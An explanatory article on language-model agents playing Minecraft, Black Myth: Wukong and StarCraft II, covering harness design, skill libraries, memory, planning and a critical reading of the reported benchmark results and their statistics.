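# Language-model agents in Minecraft, action role-playing games and StarCraft II: skill exploration, memory and planning

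## The three games and how a language model is made to play them

A language-model game agent is a large language model together with the software that gives it observations from a video game and turns its output into actions. Since 2023, researchers have built such agents for games such as Minecraft, a sandbox game of mining and crafting; Black Myth: Wukong, an action role-playing game (ARPG); and StarCraft II, a strategy game in which armies fight in real time. Many of these agents use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images (here, screenshots) as well as text. The harness is everything in the agent except the model: prompts, memory stores, tools and the code that carries out actions.

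Earlier systems were trained on one game at a time. AlphaStar, which reached StarCraft II's Grandmaster league in 2019, first imitated human replays and then improved by playing a very large number of matches against other versions of itself. Video PreTraining (2022) learned to map Minecraft's pixels to key presses from unlabelled gameplay video, but Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimus-1* that it could not take instructions in words. In action role-playing games, reinforcement-learning projects rewarded a program for dodging and penalised it for taking hits. Chen, Bu and colleagues (2024) object in *Can VLMs Play Action Role-Playing Games?* that such a program must be retrained for every new task.

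A language model has general knowledge from its training text, and in most of these agents its weights stay fixed during play. The harness therefore has to store whatever the agent keeps from one attempt to the next. It can store skills, which are named procedures that the agent can call again. In skill exploration, the agent acquires new skills by trying things in the game and keeping what works. The harness can also store memory, either of facts about the game (knowledge memory) or of particular past attempts (experience memory). Planning means choosing a sequence of sub-goals before acting on them.

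### What a player has to do

A Minecraft player starts without tools in a world of blocks, which the game generates from a random number called the seed. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone but not iron ore, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore but not diamond, and only an iron pickaxe or better can mine diamond. Making these tools requires a crafting table, made from four planks, and smelting iron ore requires a furnace, made from eight cobblestones. A diamond sword takes only two diamonds and a stick, but Li and colleagues count about 15 sub-goals on the way to it from an empty inventory, and failing at any one of them blocks all the later ones. Night falls ten minutes after the start and brings hostile creatures.

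In Black Myth: Wukong the player controls a single fighter who can strike lightly or heavily, dodge, cast spells and restore health. Most of the difficulty is timing. The Bullguard, the first boss-level enemy, sometimes chops downwards with an axe three times in a row, and a player who hits back after the first chop is hit by the second. The player should keep dodging until the series ends and then attack. An agent that looks at the screen once a second can miss the start of the swing. The game also gives few written hints and no map, and invisible walls block many apparent paths, so Chen and colleagues rate walking from the starting point to the Bullguard within five minutes as "very hard".

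A StarCraft II player runs an economy and commands an army at the same time. Workers gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on buildings, soldiers and research. Some buildings unlock others, so the order of construction matters. The benefit of a second base comes only minutes later, and a player who buys whatever is affordable at each moment never saves enough for one. The "fog of war" hides everything outside the sight of the player's own units, so the player has to scout. Running the economy, production and technology is called macromanagement, and moving individual units in a battle is called micromanagement. The three playable races (Protoss, Zerg and Terran) need different amounts of micromanagement, and Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, say Terran needs the most.

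### One turn of the loop

Researchers commonly describe this kind of play as a partially observable Markov decision process. The game has a true state, but the player observes only part of it. Each action changes the state according to the game's rules, and a reward measures how well the player did.

*AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets up StarCraft II battles in this form. In one of the simpler battles, three marines fight three marines. The true state holds the position, health and weapon timing of all six. The harness sends the model an observation made up of a screenshot, a description in words, and a list of each unit's type, position and health, all limited to what the player's side can see. The model replies with an action, such as ordering marine 1 to attack enemy 3. The game engine carries out the order, and the next observation shows enemy 3 with less health. The reward stays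 at 0 until one side is dead, when it becomes 1 for a victory or −1 for a defeat. If neither side has won after 300 seconds, the battle is a draw.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Based Game Agents*, write the model's part of the loop as a probability of producing some reasoning and then an action, given the state. Where the game hides information, the observation takes the place of the state:

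$$\pi_{\text{LLM}}(rs_t, a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at turn $t$, $rs_t$ is the reasoning the model writes, and $a_t$ is the action that follows.

A model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the context again each time, along with the latest screenshot. In the browser-game tests in *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each prompt states the game's rules, the controls, the task and the required answer format. The harness also puts the most recent rounds (screenshot, reasoning and action) before the new observation. These rounds serve as working memory and keep the agent from repeating a move that has just failed. Observations should also report errors. If the model orders a building that the player lacks the resources for, and the next observation doesn't report the refusal, the model is likely to give the same order again.

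### How actions go out and observations come in

There are four common ways of connecting the model's answer to the game, and they leave very different amounts of work to the model.

One approach is program calls, in which the model writes code that calls functions in an application programming interface (API), such as a function that walks to a block and mines it. Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, works this way. The functions handle aiming and walking, which makes a long task much easier than it is for a person with a mouse. But most commercial games have no open API, as Chen and colleagues note, so an agent that depends on one cannot play them.

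Keyboard and mouse control works for nearly any game. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for 3D virtual worlds that receives video frames and no hidden game data. It can press 96 keys, click, and move the mouse by relative amounts. Its model produces text, which software converts into these inputs by fixed rules. Alternatively, a model can name a game action such as "jump" or "turn left", which a fixed table converts into a key. Other agents use a separate controller to turn a sub-goal into key presses, mouse movements or unit orders.

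StarCraft II agents often use text commands that scripts carry out. In Ahn and colleagues' environment, the model orders workers, buildings and upgrades using about 60 commands per race. Scripts check that the resources and required buildings exist, and they run commands such as "attack" and "scout" by fixed rules. The model never controls individual soldiers, and Ahn and colleagues suspect this is why their agent did worst as Terran, the race that depends most on fine control.

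Finally, the harness can work out which actions are currently possible and let the model pick one from a list. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for whole StarCraft II matches: a fast model chooses a legal command, and game code finds a place for the building or passes the order to the units. The model cannot invent a command that the game does not have, but the list also affects how it plays. In a run with the fast model alone, the Immortal, a heavy ground unit, appeared on the list at only three decisions, and the model never picked it. After the researchers added a second model as planner and revised the lists, another unit, the Sentry, no longer appeared on them. The units such an agent builds therefore depend partly on its harness. *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) instead gives language models the complete set of several hundred StarCraft II actions.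 The models could win complex scenarios but did not consistently make correct decisions.

The model can receive information about the game as screenshots, a text description, exact data from the game's memory, or a mixture. Text and data give a unit's health as a number, while a model with only a screenshot has to read it off a small coloured bar. Exact data can also include things no player could see, such as ore behind a wall.

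*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the interface matters by running the same models on the same Minecraft tasks through different interfaces. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the four models tested, scored 30.3 out of 100 on eight survival stages when it had only screenshots, keyboard and mouse and the world kept running. It scored 51.2 with basic tools, which report the surroundings as text and offer calls such as "mine this block". It scored 98.9 with macro tools, which add ready-made routines for finding paths, collecting materials, crafting whole chains of items and fighting the dragon at the end of the game. Much of that last gain came from the routines rather than the model. With the macro tools, the same model scored only 39.6 on community-made maps of mazes, jumping courses and puzzles, for which nobody had written routines.

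A further set of runs, with the world paused between model calls, tested perception and control separately. Adding a text readout of the player's position, health, inventory and targeted block to each screenshot raised every model's score, by 2.3 to 17.4 points. Replacing keyboard and mouse with tool actions made little difference when the models worked from screenshots, but it added between 28 and 48 points for three of the four when they had text observations instead. So the models needed more precise information about what was in front of them before better controls could help. Xie and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so small differences in these scores mean little, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

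Optimus-1, VARP (Vision Action Role-Playing, the agent of Chen and colleagues) and AVA (Attentive VLM Agent) each combine these options differently.

| | Optimus-1 | VARP | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Minecraft | Black Myth: Wukong | StarCraft II, battles only |
| Input | Screenshots of 640 × 360 pixels | Screenshots of 1920 × 1080 pixels, with text recognition and object detection | Screenshot, text description and data on each visible unit |
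| Output | Keyboard and mouse actions; crafting and smelting are single actions | Python functions that press keys and mouse buttons | An attack, movement or ability order for a unit |
| What is stored | A graph of recipes; records of past successes and failures | Libraries of situations, actions and human play | Notes on unit types and match-ups; recent actions |
| Who acts | GPT-4V plans and checks; STEVE-1, a separately trained network, controls the character | A VLM picks or writes a function; code executes it | A VLM gives the orders; the game engine executes them |

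All three agents play under somewhat different conditions from a person. Li and colleagues brighten the night in Minecraft so that Optimus-1 can see, Chen and colleagues pause the fight while the model thinks, and AVA receives exact health figures as text.

### How researchers keep score

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent reaches the goal. Its reliability depends on the number of runs. Li and colleagues ran each Minecraft task at least 30 times on different seeds, whereas Chen and colleagues gave VARP five runs per task, so one lucky fight moves the rate by 20 percentage points. If an agent's true chance of success is one half, the standard error is about 22 percentage points over five runs, 9 over thirty and 7 over fifty.

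Long tasks also need partial credit, because otherwise an agent that gets halfway and one that never leaves the starting area would both score zero. Ouyang and colleagues report progress towards the goal as a number from 0 to 1 alongside the success rate, and Xie and colleagues count checkpoints such as making an item or reaching a place. In both cases a program reads the result from the game's own data, which avoids the mistakes a second model can make when judging screenshots. A run can score high without counting as solved. In one ten-hour run with macro tools, Claude Opus 5.5 killed the Ender Dragon, the traditional end of Minecraft, and scored 96.1, but left three minor checkpoints open.

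For StarCraft II the usual measure is the win rate against the game's built-in computer opponent, which has ten levels. Lv7 is the strongest that plays by the rules; Lv8 sees through the fog of war, and Lv9 and Lv10 also have extra income. Level names differ between papers, so only the level numbers are safe to compare. Ahn and colleagues and *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) call Lv7 "Elite" and Lv6 "Very Hard", while Ma and colleagues call AVA's Lv7 opponent "VeryHard". This is probably because the game's menus and its programming interface label the levels differently.

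Results against the same level of the built-in opponent are not always comparable. AVA plays Lv7 in short battles with ready-made armies, where the opponent's skill at building an economy doesn't matter. In whole matches, the choice of races can decide the result: at Lv7, the agent of Ahn and colleagues won 82 percent of 50 games as Protoss against Zerg and none as Terran against Zerg. The built-in opponent is also not hard to beat by the standards of older methods. *TStarBots* (2018) reports that an agent with hand-written rules for low-level control consistently beat all ten levels, over 100 games each, with a tie counting as half a win.

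Human baselines in this field mostly come from casual players. Li and colleagues paid ten volunteers who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours to attempt every task ten times. The volunteers succeeded in only 17 percent of their attempts at the diamond tasks, which had a 30-minute limit, even though the researchers had raised the chance of diamonds appearing from 0.0846 to 20 percent for people and agents alike. For Black Myth: Wukong, Chen and colleagues recruited 200 volunteers, about 70 percent of whom had never played the game, and these novices beat the Bullguard 15.63 percent of the time. In either study, "near human level" compares agents with players like these under the study's own time limits and rules, not with experts.

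## What a skill is and how agents discover new ones

A skill has four parts: a name, a condition for using it, a procedure, and a test of success. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that writes its own skills as short programs. One example program in the prompts, "mineCobblestone", has the agent make a wooden pickaxe if it has none, walk until it finds stone, and mine eight blocks. The program can start almost anywhere because it includes making the pickaxe. It succeeds if the agent ends up with eight more cobblestones.

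Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of skills in language-model agents, write the definition as

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R)$$

The condition $C$ takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it doesn't. The procedure $\pi$ turns observations and the history so far into actions or calls to other skills. $T$ determines when the skill has ended. The interface $R$ specifies the skill's name, its parameters and what it returns. Reinforcement learning has long had nearly the same object, called an option, with a starting condition, a policy and an ending condition. Jiang and colleagues add the interface so that the agent or another skill can call the skill by name. Their $T$ covers failed endings as well as successful ones, so an agent that should keep only skills that work needs a test of success in addition to a stopping rule.

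A single action, such as a key press or a call to a ready-made function, involves no decisions along the way. The agent normally discards a plan when its task ends, and a plan needs something else to carry out each sub-goal. After recalling an episode, the agent must still work out what to do about it. Plans and episodes can become skills, however. For example, a plan becomes a skill if it succeeds and the harness saves it under a name, with its condition and code that can execute it.

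Skill exploration also differs from exploration in classical reinforcement learning, where a program sometimes takes a random action and adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with eight options each time, random play finds the sequence about once in a billion tries. A language-model agent instead tries whole procedures for tasks that a model judges achievable, and keeps the successful ones as text or code.

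### How Voyager finds skills

Voyager works in a loop that starts with GPT-4 proposing a task, a step Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The prompt contains the overall aim (to discover as many different things as possible), the agent's inventory, surroundings, health and position, and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It also tells GPT-4 to choose a task that is not yet too hard, so an agent that starts in a desert should get sand and cactus before iron. To keep early tasks simple, the harness leaves nearby creatures out of the prompt until the agent has completed five tasks, and health until it has completed fifteen. Wang and colleagues ruled out building and planting tasks because their text-only model could not see whether these had succeeded. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up that adds images, notes that the curriculum prompt concentrates on collecting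 resources, from wood up to diamond.

GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript program for the task. The program can call ready-made functions and stored skills that the harness has put in the prompt. The harness runs the program and reports what went wrong. Game feedback may show that the agent lacks materials, such as two more planks for a stick, or the code may fail. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft, and in the next round it wrote code for a wooden axe. If the task is still unfinished after four rounds, it goes on the list of failures and the curriculum moves on.

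A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task has succeeded. It receives the task and the agent's state, mainly the inventory, and returns a verdict with advice on what to fix. If the task was to mine three logs and the inventory holds two oak and two spruce logs, the verdict should be yes.

If the verdict is positive, the harness stores the program. GPT-3.5 describes the program in a few sentences, and another model converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. For each new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving it. The harness turns this suggestion and the latest game feedback into a vector, then fetches the five programs whose description vectors are closest to it.

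Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three runs. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program and the best of the systems that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison, collected 11, 22 and 25. These counts are a generous measure of ability because oak planks and acacia planks count separately. Only one of Voyager's three runs reached diamond tools. Voyager had an easier game than a person does because it kept its inventory when it died and received a list of the kinds of block within 32 blocks.

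Wang and colleagues then removed components one at a time. When they drew tasks at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, the agent found 93 percent fewer items. Only the order of the tasks was random, not the agent's actions, but an agent that has to make a compass before it has any iron will waste its four rounds. A fixed list of ten steps towards a diamond, written by a person, also did worse than GPT-4's proposals, although a list that ends at one diamond was unlikely to produce much variety.

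Removing self-verification cut the number of items the agent found by 73 percent. Without it, GPT-4 revised every program three times regardless of the result, so the agent could not tell when to move on or what to try again. The agent also found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

The skill library made less difference early on. Agents with a library reached wooden, stone and iron tools after 6, 11 and 21 rounds on average, and agents without one after 7, 9 and 29. Agents without a library levelled off later, though Wang and colleagues give no percentage for this. One of the three runs with the library reached diamond tools and none of the three without it did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

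### Libraries that people wrote in advance

Later work has mostly confirmed how much Voyager depended on GPT-4. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODYSSEY*, estimated that a single Voyager experiment with GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars, so they ran Voyager with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 instead. Their own agent used a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters and extra training on Minecraft questions and answers, and collected more items than either version. They also call their agent comparable to Voyager with GPT-4, although they did not run that version.

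The small model could do this because it did not have to write skills. Liu and colleagues supplied 40 primitive skills, such as mining or crafting a given item, and 183 compositional skills built from them. Each compositional skill checks its own prerequisites. If the inventory has no iron pickaxe, "mineDiamond" calls "craftIronPickaxe", which checks for its own materials. A language model breaks the goal into sub-goals. For each sub-goal, the harness fetches the five skills with the closest descriptions, and the model picks one.

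Odyssey obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5 percent of 120 runs and within fifteen minutes in all of them. This result reflects the skill library more than the agent, because the library's code already contains the order of steps towards a diamond. When Liu and colleagues removed the library, the 8-billion-parameter model could hardly write working programs. The library's entries meet every part of the definition of a skill, but the agent acquired none of them through exploration. The same is true of the macro tools that Claude Opus 5.5 used to kill the Ender Dragon in the LiveCraft tests.

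Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning*, present a similar case from strategy games. Their system, PLAP, plays MicroRTS, a stripped-down strategy game made for research, with five hand-written skills: harvest minerals, construct a building, produce a unit, move units to a place, and attack. Each skill takes parameters, so one attack skill covers every pairing of unit types. Formally, a skill is

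$$u_i = (\pi_i, \Theta_i, I_i, \beta_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the procedure, $\Theta_i$ the set of possible parameters, $I_i$ the condition under which the skill is available and $\beta_i$ the condition under which it ends.

Every 100 game steps, the model writes a list of skills with their parameters. In between, ordinary code plays the game. At each step, the code checks which skills on the list are available, plans a sequence of actions for each and executes only the first action. It replans at the next step because the opponent may have moved. Skills that have ended drop off the list.

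PLAP with GPT-4o and no worked examples outscored four of Cui and colleagues' five scripted opponents. Qwen2-72B, given two worked examples and some expert tips, outscored all five, including CoacAI, the winner of a 2020 competition. Each pairing played only five matches. Six of the eight models tested could not answer any of five factual questions about MicroRTS, so they must have relied mainly on the rules and skill descriptions in the prompt. PLAP's skill library never grows, and Cui and colleagues list having to write it by hand as a limitation.

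AVA, the StarCraft II agent, fails the definition above for a different reason. It produces "skill plans" for the current battle but does not store them, so it cannot reuse them in the next one, which makes them plans rather than skills. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Optimus-1, VARP and AVA together as agents that highlight the importance of skill exploration, memory and planning. That description overstates AVA's skill exploration. It fits VARP better, because VARP saves the combat moves it generates.

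### Extracting skills from unlabelled play

Voyager finds skills by setting itself tasks. Wu and colleagues' system, COS-PLAY, instead plays whole games and then looks for skills in the records, which are not labelled to show where one skill ends and the next begins. One agent makes the decisions and a second maintains the library of skills, or skill bank. Both use the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with separate add-on weights for each agent.

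At each step the decision agent retrieves a skill $\tilde{s}_t$ from the bank $B$, updates a short statement of its intention $z_t$, and chooses an action $a_t$:

$$\tilde{s}_t = \pi^{\text{skill}}(o_t, B), \qquad z_t = \pi^{\text{int}}(o_t, \tilde{s}_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi^{\text{act}}(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t, \tilde{s}_t)$$

A skill here is a text with five entries: a summary, a precondition, a plan, criteria for success or for giving up, and a "contract", which lists the changes the skill should make in the game. The text guides the model, which still has to choose every action, whereas a Voyager program runs by itself.

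Wu and colleagues illustrate the extraction with a 20-step game of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over supply centres in Europe. The system first scores each step for signs that the agent has begun something new, such as a change of intention, a jump in reward or a fact about the board that has become true or false. Austria's change of intention from scouting to taking Serbia scored high, while a rewording of the same intention scored too low to count. The system then cut the game at the high-scoring steps, which divided it into four segments.

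The system then compares what changed during each segment with the contracts of the skills in the bank. Three segments matched existing skills, and the fourth went into a buffer of possible new ones.

For each skill, the system pools the segments with its label and keeps only the effects that recur. A scouting skill called EXPLORE had 28 segments, and the neighbours' intentions were usually known by the end of them. Only five ended with a fleet in the Adriatic, so the system dropped that effect from the contract. The finished contract held in 26 of the 28 segments.

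Finally, the system merges near-duplicates, marks overly broad skills for splitting, deletes unused ones and promotes a new skill once enough similar segments support it. During training on Diplomacy, it discovered 121 skills in total but kept only about 55 to 70 active at a time.

COS-PLAY first trains Qwen3-8B to imitate GPT-5.4's play in 60 episodes of each game. It then trains both agents with reinforcement learning for at most 25 rounds. The decision agent receives the game's own reward plus a small bonus for fulfilling the active skill's contract, minus a penalty for switching skills.

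Wu and colleagues report that COS-PLAY outperformed GPT-5.4 by an average of 25.1 percent on four single-player games. The gains were 41 percent on 2048, 12 on Tetris, 22 on Candy Crush and 26 on Super Mario Bros., over 16 runs each, though the margins of error on Tetris overlap almost entirely. GPT-5.4 had no training on these games, so the comparison alone cannot show that skills caused the improvement. GPT-5.4 did much better than COS-PLAY in the multiplayer games, winning 65 percent of its games of Avalon, a hidden-role game, against 39 percent, and holding 4.70 supply centres in Diplomacy against 2.96.

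The comparison between versions of the same small model is more informative:

| Version | 2048 | Tetris | Candy Crush | Super Mario Bros. | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 131 | 32 | 520 | 836 | 380 |
| Imitation only, no skills | 517 | 28 | 356 | 737 | 410 |
| Imitation, first skill bank | 386 | 36 | 570 | 872 | 466 |
| Imitation, final skill bank | 65 | 24 | 554 | 794 | 360 |
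| Reinforcement learning, no skills | 510 | 97 | 163 | 669 | 360 |
| Reinforcement learning, first skill bank | 152 | 94 | 354 | 621 | 305 |
| COS-PLAY | 1589 | 511 | 649 | 949 | 924 |

Reinforcement learning without skills did no better than the untrained model on average, while the full system more than doubled its score. Giving the final skill bank to an agent that had not trained with it lowered that agent's average score, and Wu and colleagues conclude that mismatched skills are often harmful. But nearly all of the drop comes from 2048, whose large scores dominate the average. On Candy Crush, every version with a bank beat the corresponding version without one. The results support training the agent and its bank together, but they don't show that a bank the agent didn't train with generally hurts performance.

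### Whether skills make ability compound

Wang and colleagues argue that a growing library makes an agent's abilities compound, because complex skills can build on simpler ones. This holds only if new skills are correct, the agent retrieves them when they are relevant, and they work in combination. A weakness in any of these matters more in longer tasks. If a task needs ten skills in a row and each succeeds independently 90 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent if each skill succeeds 99 percent of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so they should do better than this, but long tasks still require very reliable skills.

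The 73 percent drop without self-verification shows that checking greatly improves results, but a skill that passes the check may still be wrong. Voyager's check sometimes rejected real successes, for example when it did not count spider string as evidence of a dead spider. It could also accept failures. One worked example in the prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent has killed a zombie, even though the flesh could be left over from an earlier fight. Odyssey's check avoids this error by comparing the inventory before and after. In both systems a skill can pass after one success in one place, while COS-PLAY tests a contract against many segments.

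Evidence from outside games suggests that untested skills can hurt an agent's performance. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 computer tasks in fields such as science, finance and software. On three combinations of model and harness, skills prepared by people raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When agents wrote their own skills before starting, the pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. The agents stated wrong information confidently in some of these skills, left others unread, and spent effort on writing them that could have gone to the task. Jiang and colleagues report that an earlier version of the benchmark found a drop of only 1.3 points, so the size of the effect is unsettled. The agents also wrote down procedures without first trying them, as they would in skill exploration, so the result is stronger evidence against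 trusting a model's untested skills than against exploration itself.

Retrieval by description worked well in Voyager. The right program ranked first in 80.2 percent of 309 tests and among the top five in 96.5 percent. Larger libraries may be harder to search. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work by Song and colleagues in which agents with more skills failed because they selected the wrong ones, not only because the extra text crowded the prompt. In the *SkillsBench* tests, however, agents usually opened the skills that people had prepared, and many failures came afterwards. Li and colleagues also found that sets of at most three modules beat larger ones, which supports the kind of pruning that COS-PLAY does.

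An agent can retrieve a skill regularly without responding to the situation. In all 28 Diplomacy games that Wu and colleagues analysed, COS-PLAY switched from EXPLORE to its next skill, SETUP, at exactly step 5, however many centres it held. They conclude that the step number was its main signal for switching. A fixed timetable would have produced the same switch. Switching may still have helped by forcing the agent to stop scouting and start expanding, but it is weak evidence that the agent had learned when each skill applies.

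The evidence that agents can build new skills by combining old ones is strongest when skills are programs. "mineDiamond" can call "craftIronPickaxe" and continue when it returns, and Odyssey's success rate shows that long chains of such calls can be reliable when people have written the checks. For skills that the agent wrote itself, the main evidence is that Voyager's progress levelled off without its skill library. Part of Voyager's progress didn't depend on the library, because an agent with an iron pickaxe can reach new items even if it hasn't stored the program that made the pickaxe. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by emptying the inventory and starting in a new world, where the library still reduced the number of rounds the agent needed.

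COS-PLAY's skills cannot call one another and can only be combined by running one after another. In Candy Crush, the OPTIMIZE skill rearranges the board over several moves, and CLEAR then collects the points. This works because the improved board is still there when CLEAR begins, just as a pickaxe is still in the inventory when the agent reaches the ore. A well-timed dodge in a fight leaves no similar lasting result for the next move to use.

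## How VARP learns combat moves in Black Myth: Wukong

A combat move works only if its timing fits what the enemy is doing. VARP, the agent that Chen and colleagues built at Alibaba in 2024, takes screenshots as input and stores combat moves as short Python functions that press keys and mouse buttons. Each combat function contains an average of 8.6 atomic commands, which are single commands such as "dodge", "light attack" or "restore health".

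VARP has three libraries. The situation library holds recent video and the results of each step of the agent's reasoning. The action library holds functions, each with a text description. People wrote the first functions, including one that heals the character when health is low and one that casts a spell to freeze the enemy. The human-guided library holds recordings of people playing.

### From a screenshot to a key press

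VARP takes its five basic modules from Cradle, an earlier agent for games and other software. The information-gathering module reads any text on the screen and locates characters and objects. Self-reflection uses a few frames from the last action to determine whether it worked and, if not, why. Task inference then writes a description of what the agent should do next. Skill curation retrieves the functions whose descriptions are most similar to this one, much as Voyager does. Finally, the decision-making module picks one of these functions and runs it.

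The last module originally had to answer several questions from one long prompt with several images, such as whether to heal and which spell was ready, and it often made mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore divided it into five sub-modules:

- The enemy sub-module describes the enemy's health, position and current action.
- The combat sub-module checks an indicator in the corner of the screen and chooses between light and heavy attacks.
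- The health sub-module watches the player's health bar and gives priority to healing when it runs low.
- The spell sub-module tracks which spells are available and when to use them.
- The integration sub-module combines the other four answers and selects the function.

Chen and colleagues attribute the original mistakes to the model's attention being spread too thinly over a long input. They tested the division into sub-modules but did not test this explanation.

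### How VARP writes a new move

Cradle learns new functions mainly from on-screen instructions, and Black Myth: Wukong shows almost none during a fight. VARP therefore has an extra module for writing moves, which Chen and colleagues call self-optimizable action generation. After each exchange with an enemy, the module receives the latest and previous screenshots along with the results of information gathering and self-reflection. A VLM identifies the enemy and its attack, then writes a function that combines two atomic commands, dodge and light attack, to avoid as many attacks and land as many hits as possible while losing little health. VARP stores the function in the action library with a description, so skill curation can find it when the enemy repeats the attack.

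The Bullguard has at least two attacks that need different responses. When it charges with its axe, the player should dodge once and then keep attacking. When it raises the axe, it is about to chop three times in a row. VARP's first function for this attack, "fight_new_action_bullguard_raise_weapon", dodges four times and then attacks five times. Four dodges should outlast three chops, so the move is safe but slow. Later in the fight, VARP rewrote the function to attack between dodges. Chen and colleagues say this greatly improved the success rate and the speed of winning, but they give no separate figures for the two versions. The second version is also riskier, because an attack that lasts too long leaves the player open to the next chop.

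VARP has to choose the whole sequence in advance. In the runs that GPT-4o won, beating the Bullguard took 2.2 minutes and 13.5 functions on average, so one function can cover up to about ten seconds of fighting. The VLM makes no new decision during that time. If the Bullguard stopped after one chop, the function would still perform the remaining dodges.

### Routes from human recordings

Chen and colleagues recruited 200 volunteers, who produced about 1,000 usable recordings, each with video and a log of keys, clicks and mouse movements. The researchers discarded recordings in which the volunteer did not complete the task, which removed more than 90 percent of those for the Wandering Wight, a later and harder boss. Volunteers also clicked and scrolled more than necessary, so some played again to produce cleaner examples.

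For very hard tasks, VARP searches recordings of human play for the screenshot most similar to the current one. It gives a VLM that screenshot, the frames that followed and the keys the person pressed, and the VLM summarises them as a new function. The human recordings therefore serve as VARP's experience memory.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the five-minute walk from the starting point to the Bullguard. VARP never completed it without the recordings, but with them and GPT-4o it succeeded in 40 percent of runs. The volunteers played the same part of the game, so the library probably contains this path. If so, VARP was following a recorded route, and the result gives little reason to expect that it could navigate an area nobody had recorded.

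Later work suggests that navigation from screenshots remains difficult. Xu, Bugti and Verbrugge (2026), in *How Far Can We Go with Pixels Alone?*, built an agent with no language model. It uses an image detector to find doorways, ramps and other openings, then follows simple rules to turn the camera towards the most promising one and walk forward. In tests on several levels of action role-playing games, it got through most of the required stretches but failed where the view was ambiguous or the camera angle extreme. Xu and colleagues conclude that vision alone, without explicit reasoning, is unlikely to be a general solution.

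### Results on the twelve tasks

All twelve tasks come from the game's first chapter, and nine are fights. Chen and colleagues ran each task five times with each of three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They did not use the human recordings in these tests.

| Task | Rated difficulty | VARP, average of three models | Human novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 to 8: six fights, picking up an item, opening a chest | Easy | Near 100% on most | Near 100% on most |
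| Task 9: Crow Diviner | Middle | 40% | Not compared here |
| Task 10: Bullguard | Hard | 20% | 15.63% |
| Task 11: Wandering Wight | Very hard | Very low | Very low |
| Task 12: walk to the Bullguard | Very hard | 0% | Chen and colleagues call it both "challenging" and easy |

Chen and colleagues summarise these results as a 90 percent success rate in easy and medium-level combat. This figure mostly reflects the easy fights, because there are six of them and only one medium fight. Perfect scores on the easy fights and 40 percent on the medium one would average 91 percent.

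Five runs also leave a great deal of uncertainty. An exact 95 percent confidence interval contains every true success rate under which the observed number of wins would not be unusually high or low. Five wins in five runs, for example, have a probability of $p^5$ if the true rate is $p$. Setting this to 0.025 gives the lower limit:

$$p = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.478$$

So an agent with a perfect score on a task might really win only about half the time. The same method gives these intervals for the other results, assuming that Chen and colleagues also used five runs for the navigation test with recordings:

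| Result | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crow Diviner, three models together | 6 of 15 | 16% to 68% |
| Bullguard, three models together | 3 of 15 | 4% to 48% |
| Walk with GPT-4o, no recordings | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| Walk with GPT-4o, with recordings | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |

The novices' 15.63 percent against the Bullguard lies well inside VARP's interval, so the results cannot show which was better. The evidence that recordings help with navigation is also weak. If the recordings made no difference, two wins in ten runs would both fall in the same group of five 44 percent of the time. These calculations treat the runs as independent and equally likely to succeed. An agent that kept its new moves between runs should improve, so five runs would be an even weaker measure of its final ability.

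A larger problem with the comparison to people is that Chen and colleagues paused the game in its photo mode whenever the models were working, while the volunteers had to react in real time. "Close to novice level" therefore describes how well VARP chooses moves with unlimited time. Even with the pauses, VARP saw only key frames about a second apart, which Chen and colleagues blame for its failures against the Wandering Wight.

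### What the ablations add

Chen and colleagues removed two components of VARP, one at a time, using GPT-4o in both tests. Without the module that writes new moves, VARP did much worse in medium-difficulty and hard fights. They think the module helps in these fights because the enemies have more health, which gives VARP time to learn an attack pattern and use it. Without the separate decision sub-modules, VARP began to fail some easy tasks, which fits the idea that a single long prompt leads to careless mistakes.

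The direction of both results is plausible, but the first is based on very few fights. GPT-4o probably had two of the three wins against the Bullguard and Gemini one, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no recorded completion time and GPT-4o's average of 13.5 functions is only possible with an even number of wins. If so, removing the move-writing module could reduce GPT-4o's wins against this boss by at most two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

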